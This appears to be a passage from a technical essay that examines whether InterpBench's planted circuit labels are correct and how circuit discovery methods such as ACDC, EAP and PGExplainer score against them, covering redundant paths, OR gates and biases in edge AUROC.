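| Aligned components swapped | V₁ + V₂ + V₃ | Copies of x₂ | Network's output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

IIT swaps one high-level variable at a time, so it never tests the last two rows. Swapping the last component doesn't distinguish the two models either, because both then output the source's answer, 1. The subset version of the strictness loss detected a similar majority vote among off-circuit components, but here it also stays at zero, because it selects only off-circuit components and all three copies are in aligned components.

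However, the label is wrong, because the list includes a connection from the embedding to the last component that nothing in this network depends on.

Swapping several aligned components at once would expose the fault. If training selected each of the three variables with probability 1/2, half the draws would swap at least two of them. The last component could pass every such test only by taking x₂ from the embedding, because when all three copies come from the source, only the embedding still holds the base value.

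Many InterpBench circuits are too small for this example to occur in them. Even if the embedding supplied one of the three copies, the network would need two aligned components for the others and a third to compute the vote, and the circuits have only about two components on average. Reading x₂ from the embedding also looks much easier to learn than a vote among copies. The larger circuits could still contain weaker forms of this redundancy, and backup heads in GPT-2 small show that ordinary training can produce redundant routes.

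### Running only the listed connections

The most direct evidence about the lists comes from Geng and colleagues, who needed to run InterpBench's circuits in a program that keeps or replaces individual connections. They found that keeping only the listed connections can omit contributions that the benchmark's own evaluation preserves, because that evaluation keeps whole components. They therefore kept every connection leaving the embedding or a component in the circuit.

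All ten of their circuits grew considerably. The lists contained between 9 and 30 connections each, and the converted circuits contained between 72 and 587:

| Task | Listed connections | After keeping all outgoing connections |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 30 | 587 |
| Scale by the maximum (97) | 20 | 127 |
| Reverse the sequence (2) | 14 | 177 |
| Halve the second half (82) | 10 | 176 |
| Double the first half (45) | 9 | 110 |
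| Normalise token frequencies (25) | 10 | 72 |
| All ten tasks | 146 | 1,694 |

The converted circuits gave the same answers as the benchmark's component-level evaluation at every scored position, and their logits differed by less than 10⁻¹². Geng and colleagues left out the indirect-object model because they could not resolve its conversion.

The count of more than 1,500 added connections overstates how many the lists miss. Geng and colleagues count the connections into a head's queries, keys and values separately, which inflates the totals. Many of the added connections also lead into off-circuit components. The experiment replaces the outputs of those components, so what they receive can't affect the result. An added connection can matter only if it leads into another component of the circuit or straight to the output. We can't tell from the counts how many such connections there are,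 or how much accuracy they restore.

The agreement of about 99% between the converted circuits and the intact models supports the choice of components, but it provides little evidence about the listed connections because the test kept many others.

In other work, the two ways of running a circuit have given very different results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, so after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. They ran each circuit once with only the connections that ACDC had selected and once with every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start. Including every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

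Geng and colleagues' conversion is an evaluation of the second type. The 85-point figure shows that a circuit can look nearly perfect when whole components are kept and still fail when only its own connections are kept. The figure is a maximum and comes from circuits that an algorithm found in ordinary language models, so it is not an estimate for InterpBench.

A further experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests that very few connections can change which of two circuits scores better. They chose 100 pairs of equally large circuits, half from InterpBench and half from ordinarily trained models. In each pair, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well had received the better faithfulness score. Restoring the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. The researchers had sorted these connections into groups, and in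 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The median successful restoration at that level covered 17 connections. Because they tried up to ten random selections at each level, the result shows that such influential connections exist, not that a typical one matters.

One could settle much of this for InterpBench by running each circuit twice, once with only its listed connections and once with all the outgoing ones, and resampling everything else both times. If the two accuracies were close, the lists would be sufficient. A second test could replace what each listed connection carries, one connection at a time, to see whether the model uses it.

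### Backup paths and equally good circuits

The second test would need care, because a connection can matter even if replacing it alone has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by treating the point where connections meet as a logic gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component responds only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

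They compare two ways of intervening. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one signal with its value from a corrupted input, on which the relevant signals are absent. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one signal to its normal value. Suppose an OR gate has two inputs that are both active in the normal run. Noising either one changes nothing, because the other still activates the gate. Denoising either one activates the gate, because a single input is enough. The results are reversed for an AND gate, which needs both inputs.

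Adding the majority vote from the example above gives:

| Gate | Does noising one input have an effect? | Does denoising one input have an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Yes | No |
| OR | No | Yes |
| ADDER | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of three copies | No | No |

Most discovery methods use noising, so they only partly recover OR gates. Chen and colleagues argue that a greedy search such as ACDC removes an OR gate's inputs until one is left, then keeps that one because removing it would change the output. Methods that use gradients to estimate each connection's effect separately may find none of the inputs. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. They propose searching with both interventions and combining the results.

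This problem affects SIIT less than it affects the discovery methods. SIIT draws pairs of inputs in both orders, so either input can be the base or the source, and its swaps include both noising and denoising. A simple OR gate between an intended component and an unintended backup would fail in one of the two directions and raise a loss. The majority vote survives training because, as the table shows, replacing one copy has no effect in either direction.

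The intended program can itself contain OR gates, for example when any one of several keywords should trigger the same answer. The labels would then correctly list every input to the gate, although a smaller circuit might perform just as well. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs every connection of each AND and ADDER gate but only one from each OR gate. Any of the OR gate's connections will do, so ten independent OR gates with two inputs each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits.

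Makou and colleagues found something similar in practice when they ran ACDC on copying tasks that differed only in how common the tokens were in the model's training data. They did three runs for each of five conditions in each of five models. The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens tended to be larger, but the connections that ACDC selected for one frequency range usually helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same range gave different circuits that performed the same task.

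To check that the comparison could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different groups of components in six of these models, and the comparison detected the difference in all six. They conclude that discovery algorithms draw from a class of equally valid circuits.

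In a study that Makou and colleagues summarise, Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate explanation for some toy networks and found that even these had several different circuits that met the usual criteria. They also found that several alignments could fit the same network. An SIIT model has an advantage over an ordinary network because its makers chose one alignment and trained the model to fit it. But the training shows only that this alignment works. It doesn't rule out others, and several sets of connections may fit the same alignment.

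### Wrong labels, alternative circuits and coarse labels

It is easy to run together three different complaints about an edge label. A label may be wrong for the trained network, as in the majority example. It may belong to one of several sets of connections that explain the network equally well. Or it may be correct for whole heads or layers but not for their parts. Each complaint needs different evidence and calls for a different change in scoring:

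| Complaint | Evidence that would support it | Appropriate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The listed connection is unused | Replacing what it carries never changes the output, alone or together with other connections | Correct the list |
| Several sets are equally right | Replacing either of two connections changes nothing, but replacing both does | Accept any sufficient set |
| The label is right only at a coarser grain | Replacing the whole unit has an effect, but replacing some of its parts does not | Merge the parts before scoring |

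The identity task probably contains a real case of the first complaint, because any listed connections that leave its idle component are useless too. That error comes from the program rather than from SIIT. I know of no demonstrated case in which SIIT trained a model to route information differently from the labels, but nobody seems to have published the test that would find one.

The second complaint makes a single list too strict as an answer key, though it doesn't make the benchmark's circuit false. A method that finds a different sufficient set loses marks for the listed connections it leaves out and for the unlisted ones it includes. The third complaint clearly applies to queries, keys and values, and to the layers of the indirect-object model. The conversion by Geng and colleagues may be evidence for the third complaint or the first. If a circuit needs an unlisted connection between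 two of its components, the list has the right components but is missing a connection.

### Comparing methods with an imperfect key

Supporters of the benchmark can reply that a fixed answer key allows a fair comparison even if some labels are wrong. Every method is tested on the same models and graded against the same lists, which the program determined before any discovery method ran. This avoids the circularity of grading ACDC against circuits that people found with similar experiments. Gupta and colleagues argue more modestly that known circuits allow a more controlled comparison of methods.

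The argument works well if the errors in the key are unrelated to the methods' scores. The usual score is the edge AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a labelled connection above an unlabelled one, with 0.5 as chance. Suppose a share α of the labelled connections don't belong to the circuit and a share β of the unlabelled ones do. If the mistakes are random, then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

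With α = 10% and β = 1%, a method that would score 0.90 against correct labels scores about 0.86, and one that would score 0.80 scores about 0.77. All the scores move towards chance, but their order stays the same. The loss can be larger in a small circuit. If one of only four labels is wrong, a perfect method's expected score is only about 0.875.

The mistakes are unlikely to be random, though. Labels are most likely to be wrong or incomplete where a network has redundant routes, which is also where methods differ most. A greedy search may keep one of two backup connections while a gradient estimate misses both. If the label lists the connection that the greedy search drops, both methods get the same credit for that gate, although only one found a working path. Such errors could change the order of two methods whose true scores are close.

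Gupta and colleagues also describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find accurate circuits in such small models won't give faithful results in large ones. Using it this way depends more on the labels being correct than comparing methods does. A low score counts against a method only if the trained network uses the connections the method missed. The swap experiments provide much of the evidence that the network uses the labelled components, but for connections we mostly have to assume that the trained model kept the compiled program's wiring.

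## Scoring circuit discovery methods on the trained models

A circuit discovery method uses only the trained network, while the edge labels come from the compiled program. If the method ranks the labelled edges above the others, the simplest explanation is that training preserved the program's circuit. High scores are therefore indirect evidence that the labels are correct. Low scores are harder to interpret, because either the method or the labels could be wrong.

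### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran these methods on the 16 evaluated RASP models:

- ACDC deletes each connection whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over components, with a penalty for each component it keeps, and an edgewise version masks connections instead.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing what a connection carries, by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the loss.
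- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages that gradient over several points between the original activation and its replacement.

They varied how aggressively each method prunes, computed the edge AUROC, and compared the methods in pairs. The effect size here is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means no difference.

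| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and component-level probing. Its lead over probing is informative because Conmy and colleagues had found ACDC and probing about equally good when scoring them against circuits found by hand.

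The other two comparisons are weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They call ACDC significantly better than edgewise probing, but an effect size of 0.541 is close to no difference. The test they name treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and would give a p-value of about 0.7 for that effect size. The published values instead fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. ACDC therefore seems to have had a small advantage on most models, but a p-value of 0.028 isn't strong evidence of that, since there were ten pairwise tests. They also conclude from the p-value of 0.099 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

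On case 33, which checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP outperformed ACDC. Gupta and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### What a high edge AUROC measures

A method can get a high edge AUROC by identifying the right components, even if it can't distinguish the connections between them. In the running-fraction example, 4 of the 54 connections are labelled, and 48 of the 50 unlabelled ones begin or end at an off-circuit component. Such a method would rank the six connections among the embedding, the aligned components and the output equally, above the other 48. Each labelled connection would then rank above 48 of the unlabelled ones and tie with two. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC would be 49/50, or 0.98.

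So a method can get most of its score by finding the components, which SIIT trains directly. The score would better measure whether a method finds the wiring if it compared labelled connections only with unlabelled ones between components of the circuit. The running-fraction example has just two such unlabelled connections, so this comparison would require pooling many models or using larger circuits.

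This also makes the comparison with component-level probing fairer than it looks. Gupta and colleagues count a connection as found if probing keeps the components at both ends, so the method can't reject any connection inside the circuit. In this example, that restriction would lower a perfect component-level method's score by only 0.02.

### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models. They suggest that training to 100% IIA and SIIA may be the cause, and that the small gradients could explain why subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which measures the effects of interventions without using gradients.

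For example, let m be the correct answer's lead over the alternative, and let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose replacing what one connection carries reduces m from 10 to −10, so the loss rises from almost 0 to 10. At m = 10, the slope of the loss is only about −0.000045. EAP multiplies this slope by the change of −20 and estimates a rise of 0.0009. Averaging the slope over ten evenly spaced points between 10 and −10 gives −0.5, which leads to the correct estimate of 10. EAP-IG averages the slope in this way, and Gupta and colleagues also used ten points.

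The small gradients must spoil the ranking by shrinking some estimates much more than others, since shrinking every estimate by the same factor would not change the order of the connections, and hence the AUROC. Uneven shrinkage could happen when a connection feeds an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one position, because a small change in the head's input then has hardly any effect, while a full replacement could redirect its attention. Subnetwork probing may also remove components that the model needs, because its penalty for keeping a component doesn't shrink along with the gradients.

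This would lower the methods' scores on InterpBench without showing that they fail elsewhere. A language model is often unsure of the next token, so its loss usually has a larger slope than the loss of a small classifier trained to near certainty.

### Exact patching scores below chance

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, mostly scores circuits by how well they preserve the behaviour of ordinary language models. It also includes one model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification, inspired by InterpBench. On that model, the methods achieved these edge AUROCs:

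| Method | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, depending on the replacement values | 0.73–0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over input embeddings | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes, which compares activations without interventions | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |

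Exact patching ranked labelled connections below unlabelled ones most of the time, which is surprising because EAP and EAP-IG are approximations to it and would be expected to do no better. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for its uneven results. They used fewer examples because the method is slow, and measuring each connection separately may not predict the effect of changing many together.

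The second reason also applies to EAP, so it can't explain why EAP did so much better. Noise from having too few examples would push the score towards 0.5, so a score of 0.28 suggests a systematic reversal. One possible cause is the signs of the effects. Mueller and colleagues rank connections by signed effect for one of their other metrics and by absolute size for another. A signed ranking puts a connection with a strong negative effect last, even if the circuit depends on it.

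The labels could be wrong instead, though the scores above 0.7 make it unlikely that most of them are. But if the alignment is as coarse as in InterpBench's own indirect-object model, where each variable belongs to a whole layer, many labelled connections between individual heads may do nothing. Exact patching would correctly rank those connections low.

The differences among the higher scores mean little with a single model. Even random scores averaged 0.44 instead of 0.5 over three seeds.

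### Learning the labels and learning the circuit

In 2026, Tan and colleagues tested two new methods on 16 held-out cases, 15 of them from InterpBench. The first is the graph network for which they trained the additional SIIT models. It receives activations, gradients and each connection's contribution to its target, and it learns from the labels of 25 other models which connections to select. Its median edge AUROC was 0.946, which fell to 0.926 when they stopped it from passing information between neighbouring connections.

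Their second method adapts PGExplainer, a program for explaining the predictions of graph networks. A small network uses the transformer's weights to score each connection. The method is more likely to replace a connection's contribution with its value from a corrupted input if the connection has a low score, and training adjusts the scores to preserve the transformer's original output. Tan and colleagues fitted a new copy for each model without labels, and the method's median was 0.950.

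The two medians are almost the same, but only PGExplainer's is evidence that the labels identify what causes the output. The graph network learned to reproduce labels that all came from the same compiler. If those labels always included a type of connection that the trained transformers never use, the graph network could learn to select that type and would score well for it on held-out models, whose labels contain the same mistake. Its score therefore shows only that the labels are predictable. PGExplainer was fitted without the labels, so its agreement with them has to come from the transformer. It is not fully independent of them, though, because Tan and colleagues used labels from the other 25 models to choose among 18 settings.

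PGExplainer's result also depends on how it is scored. The medians above come from circuits of ten fixed sizes, but PGExplainer's score dropped to 0.887 when Tan and colleagues used every available threshold. The table shows the fixed-size medians alongside precision (the share of selected connections that are labelled) and recall (the share of labelled connections that are selected), for circuits no larger than the labelled one. The last column shows the circuit–model distance from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the model's behaviour, where 0 is best.

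| Method | Median edge AUROC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall | Mean circuit–model distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
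| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG don't learn from labels either, so they support the labels better than PGExplainer does. ACDC's score also gives a rough limit on labelling errors. By the earlier formula for random mistakes in the labels, even a perfect method has an expected score of at most 1 − (α + β)/2, where α and β are the shares of wrong labels among the labelled and unlabelled connections. ACDC's mean over the 16 cases is 0.956, so α + β should average no more than about 9%. That is reassuring, but one wrong label in a circuit with six labelled connections makes α about 17%, so roughly half of such circuits could contain one without pushing the average above the limit.

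The graph network has a higher AUROC than edgewise probing, but edgewise probing finds circuits that preserve the model's behaviour much better. Tan and colleagues point out that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the known connections. This difference between the methods would be unsurprising if some labelled connections were redundant or unused, but it could also happen if the graph network leaves out a few very important connections.

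Plain EAP does far better in Tan and colleagues' reruns than in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues found it clearly worse than edgewise probing. In the reruns, its median AUROC is well above that of edgewise probing. The reruns use a different set of models and may also differ in how they run each method. Either way, small gradients can't be a general handicap for EAP on models trained this way, and one should be careful about ranking methods from results on 16 models.

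### Missed connections

Precision and recall are much lower than the AUROCs. When each method selects as many connections as the labelled circuit contains, no method's median recall reaches 60%. This gap is possible because labelled connections are rare, at 5.7% of the total in the median case. Suppose a model has 6 labelled and 100 unlabelled connections, and a method ranks five unlabelled ones first, then the six labelled ones, then the rest. Each labelled connection outranks 95 of the 100 unlabelled ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the top six include only one labelled connection, so recall is 17%.

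The low recall could mean that the methods miss connections the network uses. They have known weaknesses that would cause this, such as dropping one of two backup paths or underestimating an effect because the gradient is small. It could also mean that the methods are right and the labels list connections the trained network doesn't use. This must explain some of the errors in the identity task, where the labels include the idle component's connections and a correct method would leave them out.

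Recall alone can't distinguish between these readings, because a missed connection lowers it under both. Knowing which connections each method misses would help more. If different methods miss different connections, the methods are probably at fault, because a connection that ACDC finds and EAP overlooks has an effect that ACDC could measure. If every method misses the same connection, its label becomes suspect. The methods could still all miss a real connection, for example when a model takes a majority vote among three copies and changing one copy doesn't change the result. The final test would therefore be to replace what the missed connections carry, both one at a time and together. I would guess that method failures account for most of the misses, since the high AUROCs show that methods usually rank labelled connections well above typical unlabelled ones, but a fair number of labels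 could still be wrong.

### How ordinary the models are

The scores matter for other networks only if SIIT models resemble them. Gupta and colleagues compared SIIT, IIT and compiled models with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning.

| | SIIT | IIT | Tracr |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight histograms and those of the natural model (case 3) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 6.87 |
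| Correlation with natural models under ACDC (average of five cases) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The first row measures the difference in how often weights of each size occur, so a lower value means a closer match. For the second row, they ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the components it rejected at each one, and correlated the resulting accuracies with those of the natural model.

On both measures, SIIT models are much closer to natural models than compiled models are. IIT models are slightly closer still. Gupta and colleagues think this may be because IIT leaves the off-circuit components unrestricted, but they consider the differences too small to support any substantial claim.

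ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the SIIT model in all but five cases, which suggests that trained circuits are harder to find than compiled ones.

To make these comparisons even, however, Gupta and colleagues gave the trained models the same architecture as the compiled ones and aligned each component with its exact counterpart. The published benchmark models, by contrast, have extra heads that the strictness loss has to keep out of the circuit, so the loss could affect realism more in those models.

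The histogram is also a weak measure, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would leave it unchanged while destroying whatever the matrix computes. The correlation is better because it depends on how the model behaves, but the comparison is still with a tiny transformer trained on one algorithmic task. Tan and colleagues also mention that the RASP-derived models, unlike language models, have no normalisation layers. In a typical transformer, these layers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it. The rescaling depends on everything in the stream, so replacing one component's output also changes how strongly later components receive all the others.

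### Is the benchmark useful?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small, that each implements only one algorithm, and that results may not carry over to the larger models researchers care about. They still defend InterpBench as a worst-case test.

Exact patching is a possible counterexample to that defence. It scored 0.28 on Mueller and colleagues' planted circuit, but on the same task in GPT-2 small it had the best circuit–model distance of any method, at 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random scores. On Qwen-2.5, another language model, it did worse than EAP on this task, at 0.49 against 0.15–0.18, which fits the worst-case view better. Preserving behaviour is also easier than recovering the true circuit, and the low score on the planted circuit may come from a detail of the ranking, so the GPT-2 result doesn't clearly refute the defence. It does show that poor performance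 on a planted circuit doesn't reliably predict poor performance on a larger model. The small models are easier in some respects, since their components either matter a lot or hardly at all, but their small gradients could make them harder for some methods.

Gupta has since become more pessimistic about the method, concluding that it does not scale and was of little use. He seems right about scale for anyone hoping to plant circuits in models the size of GPT-2 small. But calling the method of little use seems too harsh if the aim is to find faults in discovery methods. The result on Qwen-2.5 also gave reason to doubt exact patching, but a planted circuit was needed to show that exact patching usually ranked labelled connections below unlabelled ones.

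Anders raised a more basic difficulty, which is how to tell whether a method failed or the circuit was never properly planted. Comparing several methods on the same model partly resolves this. On case 33, for example, the other methods score better than ACDC, which suggests that the labelled circuit is largely there and that ACDC has trouble finding it. When every method does badly on a model, the scores can't show which happened, and someone has to intervene on the labelled connections directly.
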